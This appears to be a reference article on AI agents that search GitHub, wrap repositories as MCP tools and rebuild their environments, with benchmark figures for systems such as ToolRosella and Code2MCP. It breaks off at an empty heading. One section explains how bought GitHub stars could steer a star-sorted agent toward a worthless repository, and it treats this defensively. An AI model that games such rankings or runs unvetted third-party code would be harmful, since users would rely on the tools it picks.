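# How AI agents find public code repositories, turn them into tools and combine them, and what this means for capability and oversight

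## What it means to turn a repository into a tool

In repository-to-tool conversion, an AI system takes a software project published online and makes its functions available for an AI agent to call. Most of these projects are on GitHub, the largest public host of code, and their authors wrote them for people who would read the instructions, install whatever the project needs and write their own script. For years developers did that work for agents too, one tool at a time. Since 2025 several research systems have automated most of it, and at least one also searches for the project.

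### Agents, tools and repositories

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until the task is done. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. At step $t$ the system is in a state $(h_t, e_t)$, where $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $e_t$ is the condition of the computer the agent works on (its files and installed software). The model reads $h_t$ and produces either a final result, which ends the loop, or an action $a_t$. Carrying out the action changes the computer's condition to $e_{t+1}$ and yields an observation $o_t$, such as a file listing or an error message. The system then appends the action and observation to the conversation, giving $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$, which the model reads at the next step.

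The model only produces text, so other software has to read that text as an action and carry it out. A tool is a named function with described inputs and outputs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each input. The model uses the tool's input schema to choose these values. Every tool has such a schema, a machine-readable list of each input's name and type that also marks which inputs are required.

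A repository is a project's folder of code, documentation and history. It rarely works on its own, because nearly every project relies on dependencies, packages that other people maintain. It may also need a certain version of the programming language, particular system settings and, in machine learning, large files of trained model weights. Together, these make up the project's environment. Even with the environment in place, a repository has no input schema and often no obvious function to call, because the useful routines are mixed up with plotting code and command-line scripts.

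The code that bridges this gap is a wrapper. It accepts inputs in the standard form, converts them into what the repository's functions expect, runs those functions, catches errors and returns the result in the standard form. For example, a biologist who directly uses ESM, a library of protein models, writes a Python script of several steps. *Code2MCP* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that put a wrapper around ESM with tools named `Analyze_sequence`, `Predict_structure` and `Predict_variant_effect`. An agent with a protein sequence and a mutation to investigate can call these tools in turn without writing the script.

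### The Model Context Protocol

A wrapper needs a standard to follow. Without one, each of N agent applications needs its own connector for each of M tools, which Ouyang and colleagues call the N × M integration problem. Ten applications and a hundred tools would need a thousand connectors. With one shared interface, they would need 110 implementations, one for each application and one for each tool.

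Most of this work now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave much the same motive, that every new data source required a custom implementation. Anthropic has since transferred the standard to a fund that it co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation, as announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The protocol's website lists Claude, ChatGPT and the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the products that support it.

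Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. It coordinates the language model, holds the full conversation and enforces permissions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

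In the ordinary arrangement a person decides which servers an agent can reach. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, describe how this works: a project declares its servers in a configuration file, and the host reads the file and connects to each server on the list. The client then sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of every tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, uses a weather service as its example. The service offers one tool, `get_weather`, with one compulsory input, a piece of text called `location`. When the model decides to use it, the client sends a call. Without its identifying fields, the call looks like this:

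```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

The server runs its function and replies, here in shortened form:

```json
{
  "isError": false,
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "72°F, partly cloudy" }
  ]
}
```

The host passes the text to the model, which continues from there. If the function had failed on a bad input, the reply would have included `"isError": true` and an explanation, which the model could have used to correct the input and try again.

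The July 2026 release of MCP dropped the opening handshake and the session that tied a series of calls together (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so older accounts that describe them are out of date. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it.

An MCP client calls a tool the same way whatever code runs behind it. The server behind `get_weather` could read one thermometer or run a large forecasting model from somebody's repository. This is why a wrapper is enough to make a repository usable. A server's list of tools may also change over time, and the server can notify clients when it does.

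### From five tools to all of GitHub

Ouyang and colleagues compare earlier systems by their tool pools, meaning all the tools an agent can choose from. Toolformer, from 2023, had five tools, which its developers chose in advance and fine-tuned the model to call. It showed that a language model could learn to use outside software. HuggingGPT, from the same year, had a much larger pool. It used a language model to split up a task and pass the parts to specialised models on the Hugging Face site. Gorilla similarly drew on more than 1,600 tools from hubs of machine-learning models such as TorchHub and TensorFlow Hub.

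Hubs work well because their entries are already documented and follow common conventions, unlike most code on GitHub. RepoMaster (2025) used GitHub repositories anyway, searching through the code of whole repositories for the parts a task needed. *Code2MCP*, by Ouyang and colleagues, puts OpenAgents (2023) in the same category, but this looks doubtful because the title of the OpenAgents paper presents it as a general platform for language agents. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also groups the two systems together, but it shares several authors with *Code2MCP* and so adds little independent support.

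Some agents still use small, curated pools of tools because a person has checked that everything in them runs. SciToolAgent, a scientific agent from 2025, works from a hand-built graph of some 500 tools, and Di and colleagues mention two other scientific agents with eleven tools and four. These agents can do very little with a task that falls outside their pool. Open repositories cover far more tasks, but with much less assurance that any given call will work.

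Tounoussi and colleagues collected 78,302 candidate MCP server projects from directories, package registries and code search, in a dataset they froze in June 2026. The figure is rough because some candidates are false positives, the crawl could not reach everything, and nobody has yet measured how precise the matching is. Ouyang and colleagues compare the number of ready-made servers with the hundreds of millions of public repositories on GitHub. They conclude that the bottleneck is supply, because agents have become reasonably good at choosing tools but have too few standard ones to choose from. The comparison probably overstates the shortage, since many public repositories are coursework, personal settings or abandoned experiments that nobody would want as a tool. The argument is stronger for specialised scientific software, where the code exists but a ready-made server often does not.

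### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Papers on agents that acquire their own tools describe at least four different practices, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

In the simplest case, the agent writes a small tool from scratch, as in CREATOR, LATM and CRAFT, which date from 2023 and 2024. Wölflein and colleagues object that none of these systems can run commands, read and write files, or handle tasks that need outside libraries or model weights. They were promoting a rival system, but their example is hard to dispute. When an agent called AIDE had to classify pathology images, it trained a standard neural network, whereas a specialist would have started from one of the large models already trained on such images. Better code would not close that gap, because the agent lacks the trained model, and in medicine privacy rules often prevent it from getting the data needed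 to train one.

RepoMaster is an example of a second practice, which is to run an existing repository for one task. The agent explores the project, works out how its parts depend on each other, and executes what it needs. The agent can use complex software this way, but it leaves behind no standard interface for other agents. The next agent with a similar task has to work out the code and rebuild the environment again, which Ouyang and colleagues call brittle and unreliable. However, an agent that needs a repository only once may have little reason to build anything lasting.

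In this reference, "conversion" means wrapping a repository as a reusable tool. ToolMaker, by Wölflein and colleagues, produces a Docker image (a saved copy of a working environment that other machines can run) and a single Python function for the task. Code2MCP and ToolRosella each produce an MCP server with several tools, which any compatible host can connect to. Code2MCP can also prepare a pull request, which proposes that the repository's maintainers adopt the new files. These differences matter when comparing success rates. ToolMaker has to get one function right and has a description of what that function should do, while Code2MCP and ToolRosella count a conversion as successful only if at least three functions work.

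The fourth practice turns the repository into an agent that other agents can address. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *EnvX*, do this in three phases:

1. The system reads the project's documentation, writes itself a to-do list for the installation and works through it, revising the list when a step fails. The environment it builds includes packages, data, model files and a validation set for checking that the result works.
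2. A general-purpose agent receives this environment together with a structured account of the code. It becomes an agent for that one repository and takes requests in ordinary language.
3. The system connects the new agent to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for messages between agents. It generates an "agent card" for the new agent and a formal list of its skills, so that other agents can work with it.

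The caller of a tool fills in the inputs that its schema requires, and a known function runs. An EnvX agent instead receives a request in natural language, and its language model decides which functions to run and how. This is more flexible, but the caller is less able to predict what will happen.

The evidence that EnvX improves on simpler methods is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested it on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 tasks across 18 repositories. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, EnvX passed 28 tasks (51.85%), against 26 (48.15%) for OpenHands, a general coding agent with no special procedure for converting repositories. This two-task gap means little, because Chen and colleagues took the OpenHands figures from the benchmark's own paper and had to adapt the evaluation procedure for EnvX. With the weaker GPT-4o, the gap was much larger, at 18 tasks against 8, which suggests that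 a structured procedure helps most when the model is less able to work one out for itself. With Claude, EnvX used about a seventeenth as many input tokens as OpenHands, but with GPT-4o it used slightly more. For the third phase, collaboration between repository agents, Chen and colleagues offer case studies.

### How much the system decides for itself

Most descriptions of these systems call them "autonomous", but the systems divide the work in quite different ways. The three that wrap repositories as tools compare as follows.

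| System | What a person supplies | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker | The repository's address, the paper it belongs to, a description of the task, and the list of inputs with an example value for each | How to install the repository and how to write the function |
| Code2MCP | The repository's address | How to install the repository, which of its functions should become tools, and how to write them |
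| ToolRosella | A request in ordinary language; a repository name or link is optional | Which repository to use, how to install it, which of its functions should become tools, and how to write them |

With ToolMaker, a person has already chosen a suitable repository for the task and decided what goes into the tool. Code2MCP designs the interface itself but relies on a person or another system to find the repository. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues used RepoMaster to pick the repositories and then call the tools that Code2MCP had made from them. ToolRosella can carry out every step, starting with a GitHub search that relies heavily on popularity. It skips the search when the user provides a link, so a successful conversion from a link is no evidence that it would have found the right repository on its own.

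An agent can do all of this without a dedicated system. OpenHands passed nearly half of the GitTaskBench tasks with a sandbox, a command line and a 2025 model. A general coding agent with internet access can download, install and run a repository, and can write a wrapper if asked. Dedicated systems add a fixed procedure with tests, and a result in a standard form that others can reuse.

MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but every decision in the right-hand column of the table is made before there is a tool to call.

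### The order of the work

ToolRosella's pipeline covers the full sequence, and the other systems follow parts of it:

1. Search for repositories that might do the task, and choose one.
2. Download it and rebuild its environment.
3. Work out which functions are worth exposing, and write the wrapper and the input schemas.
4. Run the result against tests. When something fails, diagnose the error, rewrite the faulty part and test again, up to a set number of rounds.
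5. Register the finished tools, then plan which to call and in what order.

The order of steps varies slightly between systems. For instance, ToolRosella analyses the code before it builds the environment, while Code2MCP analyses it afterwards. Both run the repository's own code well before the agent makes its first real tool call. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that setup and validation both execute third-party code, so they ran their conversions on isolated machines, with network access off by default during validation.

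## Finding and choosing a repository

A tool built from the wrong repository can run perfectly and still be useless for the task. Testing the tool rarely shows that a different repository would have suited the task better, so the search matters a lot.

### ToolRosella's search, step by step

*ToolRosetta* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the ToolRosella paper that spells the system's name differently. It describes a three-step search of this kind in detail.

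First, a language model reads the user's request $Q$ and extracts up to $m$ topic keywords from it, with $m = 5$.

Second, the system sends the keywords to GitHub's search API, the interface through which programs query the site. It sorts the results by stars, which are marks that any GitHub user can give a repository with one click, and keeps the top $K = 50$:

$$R_K = \text{Top-}K(\text{GitSearch}(\mathcal{W}))$$

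Here $\mathcal{W} = \{W_1, \dots, W_m\}$ is the set of keywords, $\text{GitSearch}(\mathcal{W})$ is everything GitHub returns for them, and $\text{Top-}K$ keeps the $K$ results with the most stars, which form the candidate list $R_K$. If the list is empty, the model rewrites the request without changing its meaning, and the system searches again. For instance, the model may separate the function it needs from details of the application. A list containing only unsuitable repositories would not trigger a rewrite, because it is not empty.

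Third, the model evaluates each candidate for structural completeness (whether the repository has configuration files, a description of its dependencies and a script to start it) and functional relevance (whether the code does what the user needs). It writes a short report on each repository with the core function, a verdict and the reason for it.

The system works down the list in star order and takes the first repository that passes. If $S(r_j)$ means that candidate $r_j$ is structurally complete and $F(r_j, Q)$ that it fits the request, the choice is

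$$r^* = r_i, \quad i = \min\{\, j : S(r_j) \wedge F(r_j, Q) \,\}.$$

The model stops at the first repository that passes, so it will choose a third-ranked one that barely passes over a seventh-ranked one that fits perfectly. Stopping early saves model calls, but it means that stars determine both which repositories reach the list and which ones the model examines first.

The published case studies name the repositories that ToolRosella found, such as Analyse-Stroke for a stroke-analysis request, but not the keywords or the rejected candidates. The following trace is therefore an illustration, though the request and the right answers are real. They come from *Scientific Code Search at Scale*, for which Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues (2026) collected questions from working scientists. One scientist wanted to track the movement and velocity of glaciers from satellite observations. The suitable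 repositories were `autoRIFT`, `its_live` and `its_live_production`, all from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

1. The model might extract "glacier velocity", "ice flow", "feature tracking", "satellite imagery" and "remote sensing".
2. The last two keywords would match far more repositories than the first two. After sorting by stars, general libraries for satellite images could fill most of the fifty places, because they have more users than glacier software.
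3. The model would start with the most popular library. It would find a complete structure and would then have to notice that the library reads images but does not measure motion. If it missed this, the search would end there. Otherwise it would continue down the list and reach `autoRIFT`, provided that `autoRIFT` had made the top fifty.

If the model had searched only with very narrow keywords and found nothing, it might have rewritten the request as "measure displacement between two images", which describes the same function without mentioning the glacier.

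### What a keyword search misses

GitHub's search matches words rather than meanings, according to Pantha and colleagues. A search for software to analyse observations from the Kepler space telescope could miss a suitable tool if its author called it an "exoplanet transit photometry pipeline". A language model can help by supplying synonyms, but it is limited to five keywords.

Searches also return false matches. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of GitHub projects that run language models, treats its search results only as candidates, because a project can mention a library in its documentation without using it in its code. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) avoids the search term "mcp" because it also returns Mod Coder Pack, an unrelated project. The more specific term "mcp-server" matched 76,249 repositories in June 2026, so the top fifty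 by stars would be about one in 1,500.

Pantha and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well search systems find scientific software. It has 219 questions from experts and 5,264 repositories. They scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question gets 1 if the first correct result ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, or 0 if none of the top ten results is correct. Baseline scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.87 depending on the field and the retrieval method. Searching all of GitHub should be harder because it is far larger and unfiltered. But the experts wrote questions about repositories they already knew, so the benchmark may mark some good answers as wrong.

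Many repositories are also hard to find because they have too little documentation to search. In planetary science, Pantha and colleagues found that many README files (the introductory page of a repository) contained only installation instructions or template text, so they had to add material from linked papers and documentation sites to make the repositories easier to find.

OpenAgent, an earlier agent that also searches GitHub, judges candidates by their READMEs. *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) reports that READMEs can be incomplete, misleading or wrong. With GPT-4, OpenAgent passed 47.3% of the tasks in the paper's benchmark, but this is not a success rate for search, because a third of the tasks included the repository's address and another third included hints about it. People had also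 chosen the repositories beforehand and removed those without maintenance in the previous six months. The ToolRosella paper cites this work, so the "OpenAgents" in its comparisons is probably this system and not the general platform with almost the same name.

### Where to search, and how many to take

An agent can also look for a ready-made MCP server. Tounoussi and colleagues drew on five MCP server directories for their dataset, including the official MCP registry, Glama and Smithery. A directory entry may already list a server's tools and their input schemas, so the agent can check the interface before it installs anything. But entries can be stale, so the dataset marks whether each tool's description comes from the Glama directory or from a live connection to the server. A live connection is better evidence that the tool exists, but the live checks covered only servers that could run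 without credentials or local setup.

Some scientific fields have a middle option, which is a catalogue of software that people maintain. The Astrophysics Source Code Library has 4,398 records, and Pantha and colleagues extracted 2,491 GitHub links from them. Bioinformatics has a similar catalogue called bio.tools. It makes sense to try a server directory first, because a match there saves the whole conversion, then a specialist catalogue, and then GitHub. (Choosing among tools that the agent already has is a matter of planning.)

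An agent may choose several repositories because the task has several parts. In a ToolRosella case study on new materials for solar cells, the system used MatterGen to generate crystal structures, CGCNN to predict an electronic property, and Pymatgen and ASE to check that the structures were physically plausible. An agent may also choose several repositories because they do the same job in different ways. In the benchmark by Pantha and colleagues, a question about data from the Fermi gamma-ray telescope had eight suitable repositories, including the official software, community alternatives and tutorials. The average was 2.3 per question.

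ToolRosella takes the first repository that matches. This addresses the first reason if the system splits the task into parts and searches for each, but not the second, because the system never compares two adequate repositories. Running two independent implementations on the same data would be a good check for an important result. But each extra repository requires building another environment and adds a conversion that can fail, so one is usually enough for a routine task.

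### Reuse code or write it afresh

ToolRosella's developers built it to always look for existing code. A general coding agent has to decide for itself whether to do so. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) breaks this decision into parts: whether to use an outside package at all, which one, which version, and whether something already installed would be enough. It cites earlier work that found such decisions error-prone, especially when coding agents make them.

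*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents reuse code. It tests reuse inside a repository that the agent already has, so it doesn't cover the search for one. The benchmark has 75 chains of programming tasks built on five mature Python libraries. In each of a chain's five turns, the agent gets a new requirement and works in the same folder, which still contains the code it wrote earlier. The requirement lists the agent's own earlier functions but never names the library functions that would help.

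A reference solution determines which existing functions the agent should use. The reuse rate is the share of these functions that the agent's code calls. Ma and colleagues also recorded whether the agent opened each function's source code, and whether it rewrote most of a function's logic instead of calling it. They tested four models, each in two harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and run commands), for 3,000 turns in total.

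The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in the OpenCode harness, called 75.7% of the relevant library functions, and the worst called 48.9%. The averages over all eight combinations changed as follows between the start and the end of a chain. The second row was calculated from the published results for each combination.

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions whose source the agent opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
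| Relevant library functions that the agent called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| The agent's own earlier functions that it called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with rewritten copies of existing logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The share of tests passed barely changed over the same turns, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the duplication. Every combination opened at least 98.9% of the agents' own functions but still failed to call many of them, so access to the code was not the main obstacle, at least for those functions.

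In a further experiment with one model, giving the agent a short list of earlier functions raised reuse of its own code from 30.0% to 67.8%. When it was given the full source code instead, reuse was 29.2%. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a tool's name, description and input schema are much like an entry in that list, so the result is a mild argument for converting repositories into tools.

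The study probably undercounts sensible solutions, because an agent that solves the problem with a different library function gets no credit for reuse. It also doesn't measure how often an agent would search GitHub when it should. An agent that overlooks a quarter to a half of the useful functions in its own folder seems unlikely to be thorough about code it has not yet downloaded, but this is a guess. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) is consistent with this guess. It found that agents imported libraries in 29.5% of their proposed changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. However, most changes to an established project need no new dependency, so the low figure may reflect good practice.

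Writing new code is often better for a short, standard calculation that the agent can check against known answers, because using a repository also means installing its dependencies. Existing code is better when its value comes from something an agent can't easily reproduce, such as trained model weights or years of corrections for one instrument's faults.

### Stars as a sign of quality

Stars are a poor measure of quality even when they are genuine. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that some users star a repository to bookmark it and others to show approval to their followers. Earlier research cited in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. The other numbers GitHub displays are no easier to interpret. Many open issues, for example, can mean heavy use or neglect.

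People also buy stars. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories within short periods. They found six million suspected fake stars. In 18,617 repositories, these made up more than half of the stars gained in some month and more than a tenth of all stars. At the peak, in July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month was in this group.

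No one outside GitHub can prove that a given star is fake, but the wider pattern is convincing. By January 2025, 90.42% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub, against about 5% of a comparison sample. Most were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which an agent looking for scientific software would seldom search for. But among the surviving repositories that the researchers classified by hand, projects related to AI and language models were the largest group after spam and phishing.

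More recently, *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flagged 27.7% of the 146,655 stars of Langflow, a framework for building agents, as anomalous, mostly because they came from accounts created the same day. Bought stars would produce this pattern, but so would many newcomers joining GitHub to try a popular product, and the study does not claim manipulation.

The effect of bought stars depends on the field. Sellers usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100, which would hardly move a repository among popular machine-learning libraries. In a small scientific field where the best tool has forty stars, a single batch could put a worthless repository at the top. ToolRosella would then examine it first, and only the model's evaluation could rule it out. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* reports an experiment in which modest changes to star counts had no impact on downloads. This suggests that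 human users are hard to sway this way, but a program that sorts by stars takes even small changes into account.

He and colleagues advise against using star counts alone for important decisions. A sensible change would be for agents to use stars only to narrow a very long list, then evaluate all fifty candidates and compare those that pass. Evidence of real use, such as other packages that depend on the repository, would be a better basis for ranking. Of the packages linked to fake-star campaigns, 70.46% had no other package depending on them.

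### Maintenance, licence and fit

ToolRosella's two criteria do not cover maintenance, licence terms or whether a method suits the user's data, so a repository can have every file in place and do the right job yet still fail on all three.

Maintenance matters because a repository's dependencies keep changing after its author stops working on it. An automatic filter for maintenance is easy to write but crude. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* describes a possible filter that would have required minimum numbers of all three of stars, contributors and commits (saved changes). It would have left only 3,703 repositories and removed substantial projects with a single maintainer. Specialised scientific software often has only one maintainer, so a better test might be whether that person still answers reports of problems.

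Licence terms determine whether the user may run, change or share the code. Users generally have no permission to adapt and redistribute public GitHub code that has no licence. Some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source, and model weights may have separate terms that exclude commercial use. Publishing a wrapper may therefore cause licensing problems that a private experiment would not. Search systems can lose licence information. For example, Pantha and colleagues removed licence text as boilerplate when they cleaned the READMEs in their collection. This helps with matching topics, but the agent then has to check the licence separately.

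Fit is the hardest of the three to automate, because the README may omit a method's assumptions. Scientists often need software for one file format or one instrument. In the glacier example, a program designed for optical images may give poor results on radar images, and someone who only wants the speed of a well-known glacier may need a published dataset and no image processing. A model can check these details only if the request includes them. The programming language also limits the choice. ToolRosella currently focuses on Python, which accounts for 53.5% of the code examples that Pantha and colleagues extracted from scientific repositories in seven languages. The best program for a task may be in C++ or Fortran, in which case ToolRosella would use a weaker one in Python.

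### Signs of a poor choice

A reviewer can start with the report ToolRosella's model writes on each candidate, which gives a reason for accepting or rejecting it. If the system stopped at the first match, the repositories below it may have no report, so the reviewer should look at a few of those too. No single sign in the table is decisive. For example, a mature numerical library may go a year without changes because it needs none.

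| What to check | Signs of a poor choice |
|---|---|
| Search record | The keywords name the field but not the operation, or the system accepted the first popular result without comparing it to others |
| README and code | The README describes a function that the code does not contain, or mentions a library that the code never imports |
| Popularity | Many stars arrived within days, yet there are few issues or outside contributions and no packages that depend on the project |
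| Maintenance | All activity falls within a few days, or reports of failed installation have gone unanswered for months |
| Licence | There is no licence, its terms conflict with the planned use, or the model weights have different terms from the code |
| Fit | The examples use a different file format, instrument or kind of data from the user's, and the model's report does not discuss the difference |

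## Rebuilding the software environment

After choosing a repository, an agent has to get the code running on a new machine. The author's machine probably had everything the code needed, including packages installed years earlier for other projects, so the author may never have noticed gaps in the installation instructions.

### Why code fails on another machine

Unpinned versions are a common cause of setup failure. If a requirements file lists `numpy` without a version number, the installer normally fetches the newest release it can, which may lack a function that the code calls. Packages also have to be compatible with each other. *SetupX* (2026), a study of automated setup, gives the example of the project acme, whose optional TensorFlow and JAX components work only in certain combinations of versions. The study's agent failed to set it up even after several attempts.

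Rebuilding the environment is harder for older code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 51 setup tasks based on the code behind published papers. Five of the ten older projects needed repairs to work with current compilers and libraries, compared with three of the 41 recent ones.

Some requirements become apparent only when someone tries to install or run the code. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical sequence. A Python package fails to install because the machine has no compiler. Once a compiler is added, the installation fails again because a system library is missing. The project's tests then start but stop because they need a running database. Python's installer does not supply compilers or databases, so developers easily forget to list them.

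Even the right package name can be hard to work out. Code that contains `import docx` needs the `python-docx` package. In one repository, an agent called Repo2Run had seen the correct name in the project's files, but lost track of it and installed a different package called `docx`.

Model weights are usually too large to keep in a repository, so the code downloads them from another site, and the link can stop working. Code2MCP's structure-prediction tool for the ESM protein library works only if the weights are already on the machine. It also returns an error if the caller requests a graphics processor (GPU) and the machine has no usable one. GPU code needs a suitable chip, a driver and matching versions of Nvidia's CUDA software, and 22 of the 51 DeployBench tasks require all of these.

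### ToolRosella: install what the repository declares

ToolRosella's Env step creates a Python environment, reads the repository's `requirements.txt` or Dockerfile (a script that builds a container image), and installs the packages it finds there. If the repository does not specify a Python version, the step uses Python 3.10, which Di and colleagues chose for compatibility with MCP.

This is quick, but it depends on complete declarations. The default Python version can also cause failures. For example, Python 3.10 removed an old way of importing `Mapping` from the `collections` module, so a 2016 project that uses it will crash even if every listed package installs correctly. ToolRosella can try to fix such failures later, because its tests produce error messages it can act on.

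### ToolMaker: explore, record and save

ToolMaker has an agent do the installation. The agent starts in a clean Docker container with Python 3.12, clones the repository, reads the documentation and downloads the libraries, models and datasets that seem necessary for the task. When a command fails, it reads the error and tries something else.

Wölflein and colleagues divide the agent's actions into two kinds. A read-only action, such as listing a folder, leaves the environment unchanged, so $e' = e$. A write action, such as installing a package or downloading weights, may change it. ToolMaker records every write action. If these were $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the clean container was $e_\emptyset$, the installed environment is

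$$\bar{e} = w_n(\cdots w_2(w_1(e_\emptyset))).$$

Each write action corresponds to a shell command, so ToolMaker can combine the commands, in sequence, into an installation script or a Dockerfile. It also saves the state $\bar{e}$ with Docker's checkpoint function. During the correction loop that follows, ToolMaker restores this snapshot before running each new version of the tool, because files left behind by a failed version could otherwise make the next one appear to work.

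A person can read the script to see what the agent installed, though it may include unnecessary steps because ToolMaker simply joins the recorded commands. Running the script again means downloading everything again, so a dead link or a new package release can break it. The snapshot already contains the files but is much harder to review.

ToolMaker successfully installed the required repository for all 15 tasks in its own benchmark. OpenHands, using the same GPT-4o model, wrote installation scripts that crashed on seven of them. Wölflein and colleagues had already installed every repository by hand to make sure it was possible, so the same success rate can't be assumed for repositories that nobody has checked.

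### Keeping track of requirements

A long installation can bury important facts under hundreds of lines of output, as in the `docx` example. Pan and colleagues built Graph2Env to keep those facts in a separate graph. Its nodes are requirements, such as imports, packages, system libraries and services, and an edge $u \to v$ means that $u$ depends on $v$. Graph2Env marks a requirement as missing or satisfied where the evidence allows.

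If $a(v)$ is the list of commands that satisfies requirement $v$, the build script is

$$P = a(v_1) \,\|\, a(v_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, a(v_k),$$

where $\|$ joins the lists and the order puts every prerequisite before whatever depends on it. For `docx`, the graph links the import to `python-docx`, and the script gets the command that installs this package. When something fails, the agent corrects the graph and regenerates the affected commands. Graph2Env accepts the environment only after the script has rebuilt it from scratch in a fresh container, which catches any repair that the agent made but did not record.

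### How many conversions fail at this step

Code2MCP rebuilt the environment for 38 of its 50 repositories. The other 12 make up two thirds of its 18 failed conversions. It rebuilt the environments for all five repositories in both mathematics and linguistics, but for only three of five in each of psychology, earth science, physics and econometrics.

Ouyang and colleagues gave "environment failure" as the main label for only five of the 12 failures. They attributed three to bugs or version conflicts inside the repository, two to code that was unsuitable for tools, and two to errors in the generated interface. Their definition of a successful conversion also requires a successful environment, so a repository without one could not have passed.

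ToolRosella's error counts point the same way. Of the 81 repositories that failed on the first pass, Di and colleagues put 61 down to dependencies or the environment:

| Error | Repositories |
|---|---|
| ModuleNotFoundError (Python cannot find a module) | 25 |
| ImportError (Python finds the module but cannot load what the code asks for) | 15 |
| EnvironmentError | 12 |
| PackageNotFoundError | 5 |
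| BuildError | 3 |
| OSError | 1 |

The total of 61 may be too high, because a ModuleNotFoundError can result from either a missing package or a generated wrapper that imports a module under the wrong name. ToolRosella has a separate step to check for the wrong name, so that mistake evidently happens. Excluding the first two rows leaves 21 of the 81 failures attributed to the environment. The environment probably caused between 21 and 61 failures, though a few that Di and colleagues classed as runtime errors, such as two missing files, might also be environment failures.

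The most dramatic figure, that agents fail to build the environment in 65% of cases, is less reliable. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to GitTaskBench, but it can't be true of the better agents, since OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 48% of that benchmark's tasks. The figure may be an average that includes weaker agents, or a share of the failures only.

The software environment is almost certainly a major obstacle, and probably the largest one for scientific Python code. Di and colleagues found that repairing the generated code often could not solve the problem because its cause lay outside the repository, in a remote dependency that was no longer available or an unstated assumption about the author's system.

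### Other languages and operating systems

RepoLaunch, a system from Microsoft, builds repositories in many programming languages on both Linux and Windows. One agent reads the project's files and picks a base image, a minimal operating system with the language already installed. A second agent installs the dependencies, compiles the code and runs the project's own tests. It can use a command line and web search, and has up to 60 steps on Linux or 90 on Windows. If most of the tests pass, a third agent checks the result and saves the container. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 builds that had passed this check and found that two were incomplete.

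RepoLaunch was run on thousands of versions of popular GitHub projects. The Python figure comes from an older version of the system and has no breakdown of causes.

| Target | Successful builds | Most common cause of failure (share of failed builds) |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 92.0% | Timeout or lack of memory (25.9%) |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 89.0% | Agent could not run the tests (33.2%) |
| C/C++ | 82.4% | Timeout or lack of memory (61.2%) |
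| Java | 78.0% | Agent could not compile the code (21.7%) |
| Python | 76.2% | – |
| Go | 72.3% | Timeout or lack of memory (36.7%) |
| Rust | 72.1% | Timeout or lack of memory (22.0%) |
| Windows, several languages | 70.5% | Timeout or lack of memory (20.4%) |

A language model assigned most of the causes, so they are approximate. Each command had a 30-minute limit, and Li and colleagues expect that more time and memory would resolve most timeouts. RepoLaunch also built 23 of 25 Android projects and 22 of 25 projects for embedded systems such as the Raspberry Pi, all from Linux images.

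Li and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that Python setup on Linux is trivial and often takes a single command. In a separate comparison on 152 project versions, RepoLaunch built 78.6% of the Python ones and 81.3% of the C and C++ ones. Programs with fixed rules did much worse on Python; pipreqs, which infers the required packages from a project's import statements, reached 40.5%. Li and colleagues also found that about a third of the projects that looked like one-command installations ran into errors.

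Success depends heavily on the model. Across all 152 versions, RepoLaunch succeeded on 78.9% with GPT-5 and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. The same change raised the success rate of SWE-agent, a general coding agent, from 62.5% to 81.6%, so SWE-agent with the newer model did slightly better than the specialised RepoLaunch with the older one.

### Results on setup benchmarks

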